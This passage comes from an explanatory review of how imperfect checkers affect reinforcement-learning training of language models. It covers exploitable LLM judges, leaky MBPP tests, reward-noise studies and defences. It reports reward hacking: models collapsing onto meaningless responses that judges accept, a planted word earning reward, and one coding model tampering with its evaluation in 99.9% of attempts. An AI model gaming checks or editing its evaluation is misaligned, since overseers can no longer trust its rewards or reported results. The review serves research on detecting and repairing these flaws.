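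Similar failures happen with checkers that nobody has sabotaged. Gupta and Joshi describe language-model judges that accept some responses with no meaningful content. In one study, a model trained against such a judge came to give essentially the same meaningless response 94% of the time. In another, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed in this way. Retraining the judges on the discovered failures prevented the collapses, but a new search still found responses that the retrained judges accepted between 9% and 31% of the time.

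### Unit tests with holes

Accepting wrong answers does not always have such effects. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied the tests that come with MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks. Each task has about three tests, so some wrong programs pass. A later project wrote about a hundred extra tests per task. Zhang trained one set of models with the original tests and another with the extra ones, using the same 250 tasks for both, and chose the main analysis in advance. Zhang also used the extra tests to measure the true score on other tasks.

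After 400 steps, the models trained on the leaky tests were 0.20 points behind. The 95% upper bound on the gap was 0.75 points, below the limit of 1.5 that Zhang had set beforehand. During training, the leaky tests gave 8.37 points more reward. These scores overstated the quality of the models' programs, but the models' ability on new tasks hardly suffered.

The models did not seem to learn to exploit the holes. Programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones made up 14.5% of rewarded programs early in training and 15.2% at the end. Zhang checked all 2,821 such programs from the main model and found that just under half were truly wrong. The others mostly failed because of flaws in the extra tests. Untrained models already wrote the same kinds of wrong program. The holes also differed in every task, so a wrong program that passed one task's tests would not help on the next.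 Training therefore had no general habit to reinforce, unlike when "Certainly" earned a reward on any sum.

The small gap is less reassuring than it looks, because both sets of models gained only about 2 points on the new tasks during training. A loss of 0.75 points would be about a third of that gain. The models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and a stronger model or a longer run might find a way to earn reward with wrong programs across many tasks. Sampling 16 programs per task before training predicted well which tasks would reward wrong programs, so developers can use little compute to find the tests that most need repair.

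### Fitting the studies together

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of error determines what sort of outcome to expect, and the error rate determines how severe it is. On their reading, the disagreement between Lv, Xie and colleagues and Zhu and Kang is mostly about two kinds of error. Random flips slow learning, while wrong labels that match the model's own mistakes reduce accuracy as their share grows. The planted words and easily fooled judges gave the model a trick that works on every question, but neither of these kinds of error does.

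Training settings account for much of the remaining disagreement about random errors. One study in the synthesis found losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. It used a fixed amount of training, a KL penalty and no limit on the size of updates. Restoring the limit in a short test recovered about 6 points. Another study found that reversing up to 15% of whole groups of answers lowered reward by less than 2 points, while reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7. Lv, Xie and colleagues had instead expected errors in individual rewards to do almost no lasting harm.

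A more accurate checker does not reliably train a better model. One checker was far more accurate than a simple rule on a fixed set of answers, but the model trained with it scored only 0.8 points higher. A checker's error rate can also change as the model improves. One that worked without an answer key caught 68% of the wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones. If the model can edit the checker itself, the reward may no longer measure correctness. In one coding study, a model tampered with the evaluation in 99.9% of its attempts and solved 1.2% of the problems.

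The 58 studies cover a narrow range of models and tasks. Of the 46 that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, few used models above 32 billion parameters, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Only seven tested a defence during training against wrong answers that the checker accepts and the model can learn to exploit, and each used a single task or a few models.

Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a checker's error rates on the model's own answers at both the start and the end of training. One measurement is not enough because these rates can change during training. With the planted words, for example, the checker is nearly perfect and $J$ is close to 1 while hardly any answers contain the word, but once every answer contains it, the checker accepts everything and $J$ is 0.
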